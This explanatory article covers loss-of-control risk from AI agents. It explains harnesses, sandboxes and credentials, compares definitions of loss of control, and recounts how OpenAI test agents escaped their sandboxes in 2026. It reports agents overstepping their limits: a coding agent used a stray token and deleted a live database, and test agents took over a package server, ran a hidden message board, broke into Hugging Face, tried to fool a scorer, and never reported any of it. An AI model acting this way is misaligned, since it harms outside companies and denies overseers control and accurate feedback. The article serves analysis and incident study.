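# Loss-of-control risks from AI agents acting through ordinary software

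## How AI agents act on computers, and the difference between access and permission

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by running commands and using software tools. Companies use agents to write and test programs, manage files, search the web and handle correspondence. The agents do much of this through the same accounts, passwords and web services that human employees use. Researchers and governments worry that an agent could gain unauthorized influence over computers, and that in a severe enough case people could no longer reliably direct, limit or stop it, an outcome they call loss of control. How this might happen depends on how computer systems control who has access.

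### From language model to agent

A language model on its own only produces text, so it cannot open a file or visit a website. A second program, called the harness, turns the model into an agent. The harness sends the model instructions and a list of tools, reads the model's output, and carries out the actions specified in it.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The user types a request, and the harness wraps it in a longer text, the prompt, and queries the model. The model returns either a finished answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle stops only when the model writes a message to the user instead of requesting another tool call. Before that, it may make hundreds of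 tool calls, and a long task can run for hours with nobody watching each step.

In Codex, the model keeps no memory between queries, so the harness resends the whole history each time. When the history becomes too long for the model to take in at once, the harness replaces it with a summary. Three hours into a job, the agent therefore works from whatever version of its instructions remains. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, lists the loss of task state among the practical failures that have shaped how engineers now build harnesses.

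Older automation followed a script written by a programmer. An agent, as Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* defines it, "directs its own processes and tool use", so nobody can list beforehand everything it will try. Its performance depends on the harness as well as the model. Liu cites an early demonstration in which GPT-3.5 went from 48.1% to 95.1% on a standard set of programming problems once researchers let it work in a loop, beating the stronger GPT-4 answering in a single attempt.

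The model is a large collection of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. At one byte per weight, 600 billion weights fill 600 gigabytes, and the model needs them in the fast memory of specialised chips to answer at a useful speed. Operators therefore spread a model of that size over several chips in a data centre. The harness is a much smaller program that can run on a laptop. Codex's harness, for example, runs on the user's machine and sends each query over the network to the servers that run the model.

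An AI agent can act on a computer far too small to run its model, because the model can run on separate servers that receive the agent's queries. Whoever operates those servers can halt the agent by refusing its queries, at least as long as nobody else has a copy of the weights and the chips to run them on.

### The channels an agent acts through

The most direct channel is the shell, the text window through which programmers control a computer. An agent with a shell can read, change and delete files and start other programs. With a cloud account, it can rent computers and storage from a hosting company by sending a request. It can download packages, the ready-made pieces of software that most programs build on, from package servers. It can place orders, make payments and submit forms through web services. It can also email people and send notes to other agents, since it may give parts of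 a job to other copies of the model working in parallel.

An AI agent can do all of this without a robot or special hardware, because a bank transfer, an order for goods and a change to a medical record all begin as data sent to a computer, which people or machines then act on. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website as one of four kinds of unintended action, and rates the real-world impact of the known cases as minimal. The police pointed out that homicide cases "involve real victims, grieving families".

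### Sandboxes, credentials and vulnerabilities

Developers can run an agent's commands in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment meant to keep whatever runs inside from affecting anything outside. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as virtual computers in the cloud, with restrictions on what code a model can run and whether its actions reach the outside world.

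A perfectly sealed sandbox is not much use for software work because programs need packages. OpenAI let its sandboxes reach an internal package server so that models could install what they needed. Each such opening makes the isolation depend on another program working as intended. A sandbox may also cover only some of an agent's tools. According to Bolin, the Codex sandbox applies only to the shell tool that comes with Codex, and tools that a user adds from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

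A credential is a password, key or token that a computer system accepts as proof that its holder may enter. In the simplest case, the system checks only the credential, not whether the holder is the person the owner issued it to or whether the owner would approve of what the holder does next. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the software was meant to prevent. An agent can get access without permission by exploiting a vulnerability or by using somebody else's password, and in the second case the software is working as designed.

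### Capability, affordance and permission

People discussing what an AI "can do" often conflate its capabilities, affordances and permissions. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, distinguish the three. A *capability* is something the system can do under ideal conditions, with the best prompting and all the resources it needs. An *affordance* is a means of affecting the world that is available in the system's environment, such as internet access or an email account. A *permission* is an authorisation to use its capabilities through those affordances.

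In their example, an agent may have access to a social media site to read posts but lack permission to publish any. It may also have permission to publish but no access to the site, in which case it cannot use that permission until someone gives it access.

The distinction is useful in practice because researchers do not agree on which capabilities, at what level, would make loss of control possible, but anyone who deploys an agent can decide today whether it gets an email account. Stix and colleagues recommend the old security principle of least privilege, which is to grant only what the task requires. Some affordances deserve particular care because they lead to others. For example, an agent that can create cloud accounts and manage credentials can give itself more computers or raise its own level of access. Stix and colleagues concede that such limits also make an agent less useful, and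 they expect economic pressure against them.

Their definition of permission is slightly inconsistent. It starts as a set of authorisations, then becomes a matter of whether developers have "enabled" the system to act. This blurs the difference between telling an agent what it may do and restricting what it can do. Codex does both. Its harness adds a message to the prompt explaining which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask before running a command, and a separate sandbox restricts what the shell can do. The agent can disregard the message, but to get around the sandbox's restrictions it has to find a way out.

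If a rule forbids an action but no technical barrier prevents it, an agent can break the rule even during an ordinary task like shopping. Stix and colleagues mention a user who asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser, just to find the cheapest option. Operator bought it, although OpenAI had trained it to ask before making purchases.

### A worked example: the password in the file

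Suppose a developer at a small online shop asks an agent to fix a bug that produces wrong delivery dates. The developer gives it the project folder, a shell, and a login for a test database of invented orders. The agent rewrites the faulty lines and runs the program to check them, but the test database rejects the login because a colleague changed the password last week. The agent searches the folder for the new password and finds an old settings file containing a password for the live database, which holds real customers' records.

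Finding the password has not changed the agent's capabilities, since the model could already write database commands. Its affordances have grown a great deal, because it can now read, alter or delete every order the shop has taken, and can also reach the backups if the same password opens them. Its permissions have not changed. It may edit the code and use the test database. Nobody told it to leave the live database alone, most likely because nobody remembered that the password was there. A contractor who found the password would probably understand, without being told, not to use it.

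The model itself might stop at this point, because training can make it more likely to report the broken login and wait. Anthropic reinforces that choice by placing Claude in ambiguous situations during training. Claude checks in with the user roughly twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones. But training only makes a model more likely to stop and ask, so the agent will sometimes carry on instead.

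The next place to set a limit is the harness, which could refuse to connect to anything except the test database, or hold the command until someone approves it. Liu treats this as a separate layer that determines when an action the model proposes may be carried out. In Anthropic's products, a user can set an action to always go ahead, to wait for approval or to be blocked. The setting has to be specific enough, however, because a rule that allows "database commands" covers the real orders as well as the invented ones.

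The shop could also have restricted the database account itself. It could have issued a password that allowed only reading, or one that did not work from a developer's machine, and it could have kept the backups under a separate credential. These restrictions are the first thing to fix because they hold whatever commands the model issues and however carelessly someone configured the harness.

Finally, a human reviewer can refuse an action, provided the harness is set to request approval and the reviewer reads the request. Anthropic acknowledges that people stop paying attention to repeated approval requests, so its coding product offers a mode in which the user approves the whole plan at the start. That would not help much here, because a plan written before the login failed would not mention the live database.

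Something similar happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* relays founder Jer Crane's account. Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it hit a credential mismatch. It searched unrelated files, found a token with the highest level of access, and deleted the company's live database and its backups. SC Media's *AI coding agent deletes production database in seconds* reports that the deletion took a single request to the hosting provider and that the token had broad scope. Nine seconds is too short for a reviewer who checks only occasionally to step in, but a token that could not delete data would have prevented the loss even without a reviewer.

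### Misuse, overstepping and malfunction

An agent can end up somewhere it has no permission to be for quite different reasons, and the remedies differ accordingly.

In misuse, the wrongdoer is the user, who directs an AI agent to break into a computer system. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* treats malicious use as a separate risk category from loss of control, which is sensible because the user controls the agent.

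An agent oversteps when, while working on a legitimate task, it goes beyond its permissions without being asked to, because the extra step helps, or seems to help, with the task. The agent at the online shop would be overstepping if it used the live password to finish its test. The Institute counts "acquiring elevated permissions" beyond authorised boundaries among its warning signs of loss of control. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that its models had got out of their isolated test environments and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and called this evidence that agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four cases of unauthorised access, and its *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its Claude Mythos 5 model went beyond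 the intended scope of a security test in nine of 43 test runs.

A malfunction serves no goal. For example, a garbled file path may cause an agent to delete the wrong folder, or a harness may restart after a crash and repeat a payment. Stix and colleagues call such events "pure malfunctions" and distinguish them from misalignment, in which a system pursues something other than what people intended. They expect pure malfunctions to continue occasionally even if misalignment is completely solved.

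Real cases do not always fit one category. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read, such as an order to forward the user's last ten messages. This looks to the user like overstepping, but it is misuse because a person is directing the agent. The PocketOS case is harder to classify. The agent clearly overstepped when it took a token from unrelated files to get past an obstacle. But wiping the live database did not help with its task, a routine job in a test environment, so that part looks more like a blunder, unless the agent knew what it was about to delete.

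## What counts as loss of control

Published definitions differ on whether PocketOS, the company whose coding agent wiped its live database, lost control of that agent for nine seconds or lost only data. The difference now matters outside research because lawmakers have begun to use the term. Stix and colleagues note that California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of the most advanced models must identify and report.

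### Where the definitions part

Stix and colleagues compared the definitions in circulation in 2025 and found no common one. These five come from governments, lawmakers or large groups of experts:

- The International AI Safety Report, an expert review that 29 governments back, applied the term in 2025 to AI systems that operate outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". Under the current wording, regaining control must be impossible or extremely costly.
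- Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, keep the phrase "no clear path". They include cases in which people passively cede control as well as cases in which an AI system actively undermines it.
- Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report from the research institute RAND, describe human oversight failing to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, "leading to unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences".
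- The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI applies the term to the danger that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".
- A bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 lists seven kinds of behaviour, any one of which is enough. They include acting contrary to instructions, operating beyond the intended scope and subverting shutdown mechanisms.

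The Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus require a loss that is hard or impossible to undo, and the other three do not. Stix and colleagues give the example of an AI system that cheats to get a high score on a test. This counts as loss of control under the EU's wording because the user cannot reliably direct the system, but not under the Safety Report's because the user can easily stop it.

Only RAND's definition makes catastrophe a criterion, and the word "potentially" means that a near miss also counts. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill mentions harm to humanity only in the last of its seven items, so an agent that harmlessly oversteps its instructions still qualifies. The EU's definition does not mention harm, but the Code classes loss of control as a systemic risk, and systemic risks must have a significant effect on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. Stix and colleagues conclude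 that the drafters did not mean to cover a single agent making an unwanted purchase, although the wording alone would cover it.

None of the five requires an AI smarter than people, though some other authors tie loss of control to superintelligence. The 2025 edition of the Singapore Consensus gave artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most cognitive work as well as humans) as its example of a system that might escape control. The 2026 edition dropped the example.

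RAND's definition also differs from the rest because it tests for oversight rather than control. Oversight means watching and checking what a system does, while control includes being able to change it. A person can have one without the other. Someone watching a log during a nine-second deletion can see it happen but can't prevent it, while a manager who never reads the logs may still be able to cut off the agent's access at any moment. Casper and Mindermann combine the two by defining control as monitoring a system and intervening where needed.

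*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that most other authors never define control. It proposes that being in control means being able to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this view, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. If an agent scrambles a hospital's appointment system, for example, the hospital can no longer treat patients as planned, even though the agent has not gained control of anything. Control also depends on whose goals are at stake and at what level. The hospital may lose control of its appointments for a week but still control its budget.

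Chin and colleagues accept that, by their definition, people have been losing control of things for a very long time, including to AI systems far below superintelligence. The definition is therefore useful for working out how something went wrong, but it would be a poor trigger for an emergency response because events would meet it constantly.

### Apollo's two axes and three degrees

Stix and colleagues tried to define loss of control by looking at the events people describe when they write about it. They place each event on two axes. *Severity* is how many people the event affects and how badly. *Persistence* is how hard it is to stop the AI system from doing more damage and to halt the damage already under way. It does not include how hard it is to repair damage already done.

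Stix and colleagues then divide events into three degrees. A *deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, though doing so may take great resources. *Strict loss of control* is permanent and as severe as possible, as with human extinction. They reserve the term "loss of control" for the bounded and strict degrees.

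To find out where published scenarios fall, they reviewed 130 works and kept the passages that explained in some detail how an AI system could bring about an outcome. Forty of these met at least one of the definitions from the EU, the bill, the Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus. Only 12 were specific enough to allow an estimate of economic damage, which they used to measure both severity and persistence.

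Stix and colleagues based their estimates on comparisons with real disasters. In one scenario, an AI system helps terrorists release biological weapons around the world, and they estimated the cost at $14.4 trillion, roughly that of COVID-19. In another, an AI system hacks into banks and steals "billions of dollars", which they took to mean about $3 billion. For extinction, they averaged $600 trillion, from a calculation that values each human life at $50,000, and $487 trillion, the world's total wealth.

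They plotted the results on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 100, using this formula:

position = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

On that scale, every tenfold increase in damage adds just under 7 points. The bank theft scores about 64 and the pandemic about 89, although the pandemic does 4,800 times as much damage. The line between deviation and bounded loss of control is 62, or $1.4 billion. A 2011 US government risk assessment treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, and Stix and colleagues adjusted that figure for inflation to set the line. Eight of the 12 scenarios qualified as bounded loss of control and the other four, all about extinction, as strict.

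The three degrees are useful, but the graph adds less than it seems to. Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for both axes, so every point falls on the diagonal and the graph effectively has one dimension. It cannot show an event that does little financial damage but is nearly impossible to stop. They defend this shortcut by arguing that longer disasters generally cost more. That is true of blackouts and recessions, but less obviously true of a hidden copy of a model that has not yet done anything.

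The dollar amounts are also very rough. For a scenario in which an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure across the United States, Stix and colleagues scaled up the costs of two hurricanes and got a range of $1.28 trillion to $25.4 trillion. The lower boundary could also easily have been different, since the same government assessment used $100 million for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure.

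Stix and colleagues infer from the plot that the term "loss of control" excludes events below the $1.4 billion line, and therefore everything that had happened by late 2025. This inference is the weakest step in their argument because people write scenarios to warn about disasters, so a collection of scenarios will contain few small events whatever the term means. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that economic damage may not be the best measure and suggest health or wellbeing instead, but changing the measure would not fix this selection problem.

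### Control as a loop of commands and feedback

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies a safety engineering method to AI. STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) describes an organisation and its machines as control loops, and STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the procedure for finding how those loops can fail.

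In the example of the online shop whose agent found a password to the live database, the owner is the controller, who gives commands. A channel such as the harness's stop button carries those commands to the controlled process, which is the agent and the data it works on. Another channel, such as an activity log, carries back information about what happened. The owner compares that information with a mental picture of how the agent behaves, called the process model, and decides on the next command. The owner is in control as long as this keeps the system within certain limits, called safety constraints, and loses control when the system goes outside them, whether briefly or permanently.

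STPA then lists the ways a command can be unsafe. The owner may fail to give a necessary command, give an unnecessary one, give a command at the wrong time, or keep one in force for too long or not long enough. Timing is a particular problem with AI agents because they can act much faster than a person can read.

Any link can cause this without hostile intent. The log may arrive late or leave out the important line. The stop command may be delayed on the network. The owner may overestimate the agent and give it work it will botch, or underestimate it and rely on barriers it can get past. Rules may be missing because regulators have not caught up with the technology. Managers may also relax a rule after a quiet year, mistaking luck for proof that they never needed it. Even when every component works as designed, the combination can produce an accident.

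Barrett and colleagues' list of control failures includes AI systems that deceive their controllers or pursue goals of their own. It also includes an AI system that ignores a command because it understands the system's purpose better than the controller does and obeying would cause harm. Control has failed in that case even if the outcome is good.

Control often weakens before it fails. Barrett and colleagues draw here on the work of Nancy Leveson, the engineer behind STAMP, who found that organisations grow complacent when nothing goes wrong and that people's understanding of a system goes out of date as it changes. Several weaknesses build up until some event exposes them together. Leveson advises fixing both the fault that set off the accident and the organisation that let the weaknesses build up. Regular audits can find such weaknesses while the system still appears to be working.

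Barrett and colleagues analyze a single simple loop, in which a human controls a process that includes an AI system. They leave out groups of agents, people who sabotage control, and loops in which an AI system is the controller. They do not know whether the method would work for superintelligence. The method also depends on someone deciding which outcomes are unacceptable, so two competent analysts could study the same event and disagree about whether anyone had lost control.

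### Four invented cases

Suppose the agent at the online shop deletes the live orders, and the owner stops it and restores everything from backups within a day. In a second case, an agent working for one firm enters another firm's servers although nobody asked it to, and the second firm finds and removes it four days later, at a cost of $2 million. In a third, a copy of a model is running on rented machines and nobody responsible for the model knows, but the copy has so far done no damage. In a fourth, a national pensions office has for ten years used an AI system to calculate payments. The system follows every instruction correctly, but the staff who could do the work without it have left, and switching it off would stop the payments.

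| Case | EU Code, wording alone | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Somani and colleagues (RAND) | Casper and Mindermann (Singapore) | Stix and colleagues (Apollo) | What failed in the loop, after Barrett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted database | Yes | Yes | No, the harm is too small | No, the owner recovered quickly | Deviation | The stop command came too late |
| Entry into another firm's servers | Yes | Yes | Depends what the servers ran | No, the firm removed the agent | Deviation | Feedback came days late |
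| Unnoticed copy | Yes | Yes | Not yet, no consequences | Depends whether anyone could find and stop it | Deviation, going by damage so far | No feedback at all |
| Dependent pensions office | Unclear, the off switch works but is unusable | No | Unclear | Probably, people ceded control passively | Outside the scheme | Nobody dares give the command |

Every case counts as loss of control under some definitions but not others. The deleted database and the intrusion count only under definitions that require neither lasting loss of control nor great harm. If the EU's requirement of a significant effect on the market applies, the EU definition excludes them too.

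The unnoticed copy is harder to classify. Whether there is a clear path to regaining control depends on where the copy is and who could switch it off, and nobody is looking for it. A single phone call might be enough to shut it down, or it might be practically impossible to remove. Apollo's measure puts it at the bottom of the scale because it has caused no damage, although its persistence could be very high.

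The answer can also depend on how the copy got there. If someone deliberately started it and told it to cover its own costs, it would be doing what its operator intended, and most of the bill's list would no longer apply. However, Casper and Mindermann count the deliberate release of highly autonomous agents as a route to loss of control, and point to existing agents that earn cryptocurrency to keep themselves running.

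The AI system at the pensions office has done nothing wrong, so a definition based on misbehaviour would exclude this case. Stix and colleagues leave this kind of gradual disempowerment out of their scheme because it is so uncertain. Barrett and colleagues include it directly. One of the failures they describe is a controller who knows a shutdown is necessary but will not order it because too much depends on the system. In the terms of Chin and colleagues, the office still achieves its goal of paying pensions every month but can no longer set the goal of doing so without the AI system.

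### False alarms and late alarms

A broad definition of loss of control produces large numbers that are hard to interpret. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, reports over 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly double the figure for June. The count comes from the Loss of Control Observatory, which the UK government's AI Security Institute funds. It includes AI systems that lied or ignored instructions as well as ones that escaped their users' control. According to AInauten's *Sharp rise in incidents of AI escaping users’ control, research finds*, a news item on an aggregator site, the Observatory monitors user reports on the social media platform X. The number can therefore rise because agents behave worse, more people use them, or more people post about them. The near-doubling deserves investigation,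 but it does not show that AI systems became twice as hard to control.

Stix and colleagues worry that if officials keep hearing about loss of control and find only a chatbot that ignored an instruction, they may come to treat the whole risk as speculation.

One argument for a broad definition is that a strict one may identify loss of control too late for anyone to act. Stix and colleagues themselves call loss of control a potentially "creeping" problem, in which nobody can identify the moment when control was lost. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it. An official who waits for proof that there is no clear path back may therefore wait until containment no longer works. A broad definition also covers small failures, which are the only ones people can study safely. Leveson's work on accidents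 suggests that the weaknesses behind a large failure usually exist before it happens.

A defender of the narrow definition can accept all of this and still object to calling small failures "loss of control". A government could collect reports of them under another name, just as aviation authorities investigate near misses without calling them crashes. Stix and colleagues similarly use the term "deviation", and they say that some deviations may be early warnings of something worse.

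That reply works if somebody does collect the reports. Much of the dispute comes from using one term for two purposes. An incident register should have a low bar, because an unnecessary entry does little harm. The bar should be much higher for triggering emergency powers or shutting down a service that millions of people use. A single yes-or-no definition will be wrong for at least one of these purposes.

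A graded scale avoids some of the trouble with a strict definition. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) defines loss of control fairly strictly, as models departing so far from their authorised limits that an operator "can no longer prevent or constrain undesired outcomes". But the institute also grades warning signs by level, and at Level 5 corrective measures no longer work and the harm is large-scale. Its *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) places three of that year's incidents at Level 2. Someone still has to decide which level calls for which response, and in 2025 Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response.

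## The intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their sandboxes and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents were trying to get a high score on a security test, and nobody had told them to break in. OpenAI had seen warning signs since May, and on June 27 an alert reached its on-call staff, who advised that there was no need to stop the test.

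Most of what the public knows comes from three investigations. Hugging Face studied its own logs, at first without knowing who the attacker was. OpenAI studied its own systems and models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked on OpenAI's premises to study the agents' messages and reasoning for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests what AI models can do, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which works on AI safety.

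### The test and the missing safeguards

The test, called ExploitGym, consists of 898 capture-the-flag exercises. In each one, the agent receives a program with a known vulnerability and must write an attack that uses the vulnerability to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. According to the agents' instructions, getting the flag any other way would count as a failure.

Some of the exercises are impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 26, none of the company's models had solved 198 of them, or 22%. Wijk and colleagues cite the test creators' estimate that 30–40% cannot be solved in the intended way. Part of the gap between the two figures may come from OpenAI's scorer, which checked only whether the flag was right, not how the agent had got it.

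OpenAI ran the test on several models. A research model for internal use was behind most of the intrusion. It was similar in scale to the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on this model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The test is meant to find the upper limit of a model's hacking ability. The filters that normally block dangerous hacking work would have spoiled that measurement, so OpenAI switched them off. The agents also ran without the standing instructions that OpenAI gives its commercial agents, and without the second model that can review risky actions before they happen. According to OpenAI's summary of the incident, the company was not running its chain-of-thought monitors, which check the text in which a model reasons before it acts. It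 is harder to see why OpenAI left these out, since monitors that only alert staff would not have spoiled the measurement.

### Warnings from May to early July

The internal package server that the sandboxes could reach ran Artifactory, a program made by the company JFrog. Unlike the sandboxes, the server had direct internet access. On May 12, during a training run, an agent that needed a missing file left a note on the server asking whether any other agent had it. OpenAI had given the agents a shared credential for downloading packages, so the agent did not have to break in to leave the note. The next day, other agents began finding such notes and adding their own, and they gradually came to use the server as a message board.

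On May 26, agents exploited a flaw in the package server to reach the internet. Around the same time, a team inside OpenAI noticed the message board activity and some of the forbidden internet access. Also on May 26, agents in a separate project, which had limited web access, found six Hugging Face user credentials exposed online and used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the July intrusion, which came six weeks later.

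On June 26, agents working on ExploitGym used a previously unknown flaw to make themselves administrators of the package server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to the ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the package server as a message board and as a way into the network. At that point, the on-call staff advised against stopping the run. The agents carried on for another week, until their traffic knocked out the server late on July 4.

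The outage finally led to a full security investigation. On July 5, responders found an unauthorized account and signs that someone had gained administrator control of the server. They took it offline, removed the shared credential from new work, blocked the known flaw and rebuilt the server, which also erased the message board. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog on July 6 and restarted its hacking tests on July 7.

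This was a reasonable response to a break-in, but it dealt with the flaw and not with the agents that had searched for it. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not realise that the message board existed or that the communication between agents mattered. The team that had noticed it in May and the responders who had seen it in June evidently had not made this clear to them. The research model had also trained while the first board was active, and erasing the notes did not undo that training.

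### A new message board

Agents had internet access again just after midnight UTC on July 8. By that evening they had found a new way to leave notes on the rebuilt server. The main message board began when an agent that had concluded its task was impossible asked the others for ideas. Another agent, on finding the board, reasoned, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Within three hours of the first post, 53 agents had posted more than 1,000 messages.

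By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part. The ones that did were usually stuck on impossible tasks. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from the 198 that no model had solved.

The agents soon began to divide up the work. One agent with an unusually large computing budget sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. The agents it recruited often passed work on to others. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their chances on the test. The agents also developed rules for pausing or vetoing each other's actions, with mixed results. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did.

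Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, which they could have submitted for full marks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and wrongly believed that OpenAI's scorer would also check their method, so they kept looking for ways to fool it. The attack on Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

### Inside Hugging Face

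On July 9, agents took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, was running for a related security test called CyberGym. This gave them a base outside OpenAI. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes Modal's technology chief as saying the platform itself "was not compromised in any way". The customer had left open an entry point that let anyone on the internet run code.

On July 10, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the message board. Early the next morning, the same agent found a flaw in how Hugging Face processes uploaded datasets, which let it read files on one of the company's servers, including credentials for its production systems. Hundreds of agents then stopped their other work to join the attack, and the share of active agents on the board taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%. That afternoon, another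 agent used a second flaw to run its own commands on a Hugging Face server, and in less than 13 hours the agents had administrator-level access to several clusters (groups of connected servers).

About 700 agents joined the attack in all. OpenAI's technical report says they:

- ran code on 41 production servers and gained full control of at least one machine
- downloaded four private code repositories
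- collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts, code repositories and staff messaging platform

One agent also altered a private code repository and proposed the change for approval, but the change never reached a released product.

Hugging Face's reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13 (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). Most of them failed (Fortune, 2026). The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or CyberGym. They could have reached much more, and they had shown that they could modify Hugging Face's computing infrastructure. The damage stayed small mainly because they were looking for something specific.

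Hugging Face detected the intrusion with an AI system that sorts security signals, and locked the agents out on July 13. Many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, had already stopped at the same moment, at about 01:30 UTC on July 12. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably ended them. If so, Hugging Face's defenders were partly lucky, because the attack was much weaker for its last day and a half.

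### The agents that refused or objected

One agent looked at the message board, reasoned that the hacking was "clearly unethical" and declined to join. Another kept exploring Hugging Face's systems with stolen credentials but decided not to restart or delete any of its machines.

The agents could also restrain one another. One discovered that it could send email from the application on Modal and asked on the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person into giving access), and no email went out. The agent that vetoed it appears to be the one that had found the 14 credentials and the first way into Hugging Face's servers. It seems to have considered deceiving a person worse than breaking into a company.

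OpenAI's summary discusses these refusals at length. Wijk and colleagues found that ethical concerns rarely changed what the agents did. Many agents recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task and attacked it anyway. In OpenAI's own example, an agent held back because it had no authority to touch an outside company's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

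No agent reported the intrusion to a human. A search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered doing so. Some reasoned that reporting was not their job, and others saw no way to do it and did not look for one.

### Inside OpenAI's own systems

Agents were also attacking OpenAI's research network. On July 9, they planted an altered copy of a test program on the package server, although OpenAI found no sign that any machine ran it. On July 13, they used another previously unknown flaw to regain administrator access to the server. They continued attacking the network for six days after Hugging Face shut them out.

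On July 19, agents used a publicly known flaw in the operating system to take control of a machine and move into connected systems. In a separate test run that day, other agents gained administrator control of a research cluster and reached stored cloud credentials. They also created public entry points that may have exposed part of OpenAI's research infrastructure to the internet.

The agents in that separate run used a third model, which had no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Earlier agents had left the necessary keys on the package server, so these agents did not have to find their own way in. Stopping the earlier agents would not have been enough, because the keys would still have been there for any later agent to use.

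### How OpenAI found out

On July 16, Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which described an intrusion by "an autonomous AI agent system". The company said it did not know which model was involved and that it had informed law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was safe.

On July 19, unusual activity connected with the package server set off an alert at OpenAI. Staff saw no link with Hugging Face at first. They began stopping the ExploitGym runs and, on July 20, found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. When they asked Hugging Face to revoke these credentials, they learned that it had already revoked two of them while responding to an intrusion into its systems. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison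 (2026) identifies this as the moment OpenAI discovered that it was responsible. OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21, eight days after the attack ended.

As far as the published accounts show, the models ran only on OpenAI's servers. The company could have halted every agent by ending the test, much as it did once it understood the problem, but from July 8 to July 19 it did not know that it needed to. In the control loop that Barrett and colleagues describe, the command still worked but the feedback had failed.

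In the first hours of July 20, responders disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down everything running on the research model's family, but on July 29 OpenAI found and shut down one more version that was still in light use.

Schneier, a security expert, asked why the authorities were not charging OpenAI under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. He compared the case to the Morris worm, a program that spread across the early internet in 1988 after a student released it as an experiment. He suggested that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis.

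### What each investigation could examine

Hugging Face used its own logs and those it recovered from the agents' base on Modal to trace what the agents did to its servers, but it could not see what had happened inside OpenAI. When it tried to use commercial AI models to help with the analysis, they refused to process the attack commands because their safeguards could not tell a defender from an attacker. The company instead used GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download and run.

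OpenAI had by far the most data and decided for itself what to investigate. Outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped validate its key findings. OpenAI's report concentrates on technical lessons. A separate review of how the company responds to such incidents was still under way in August.

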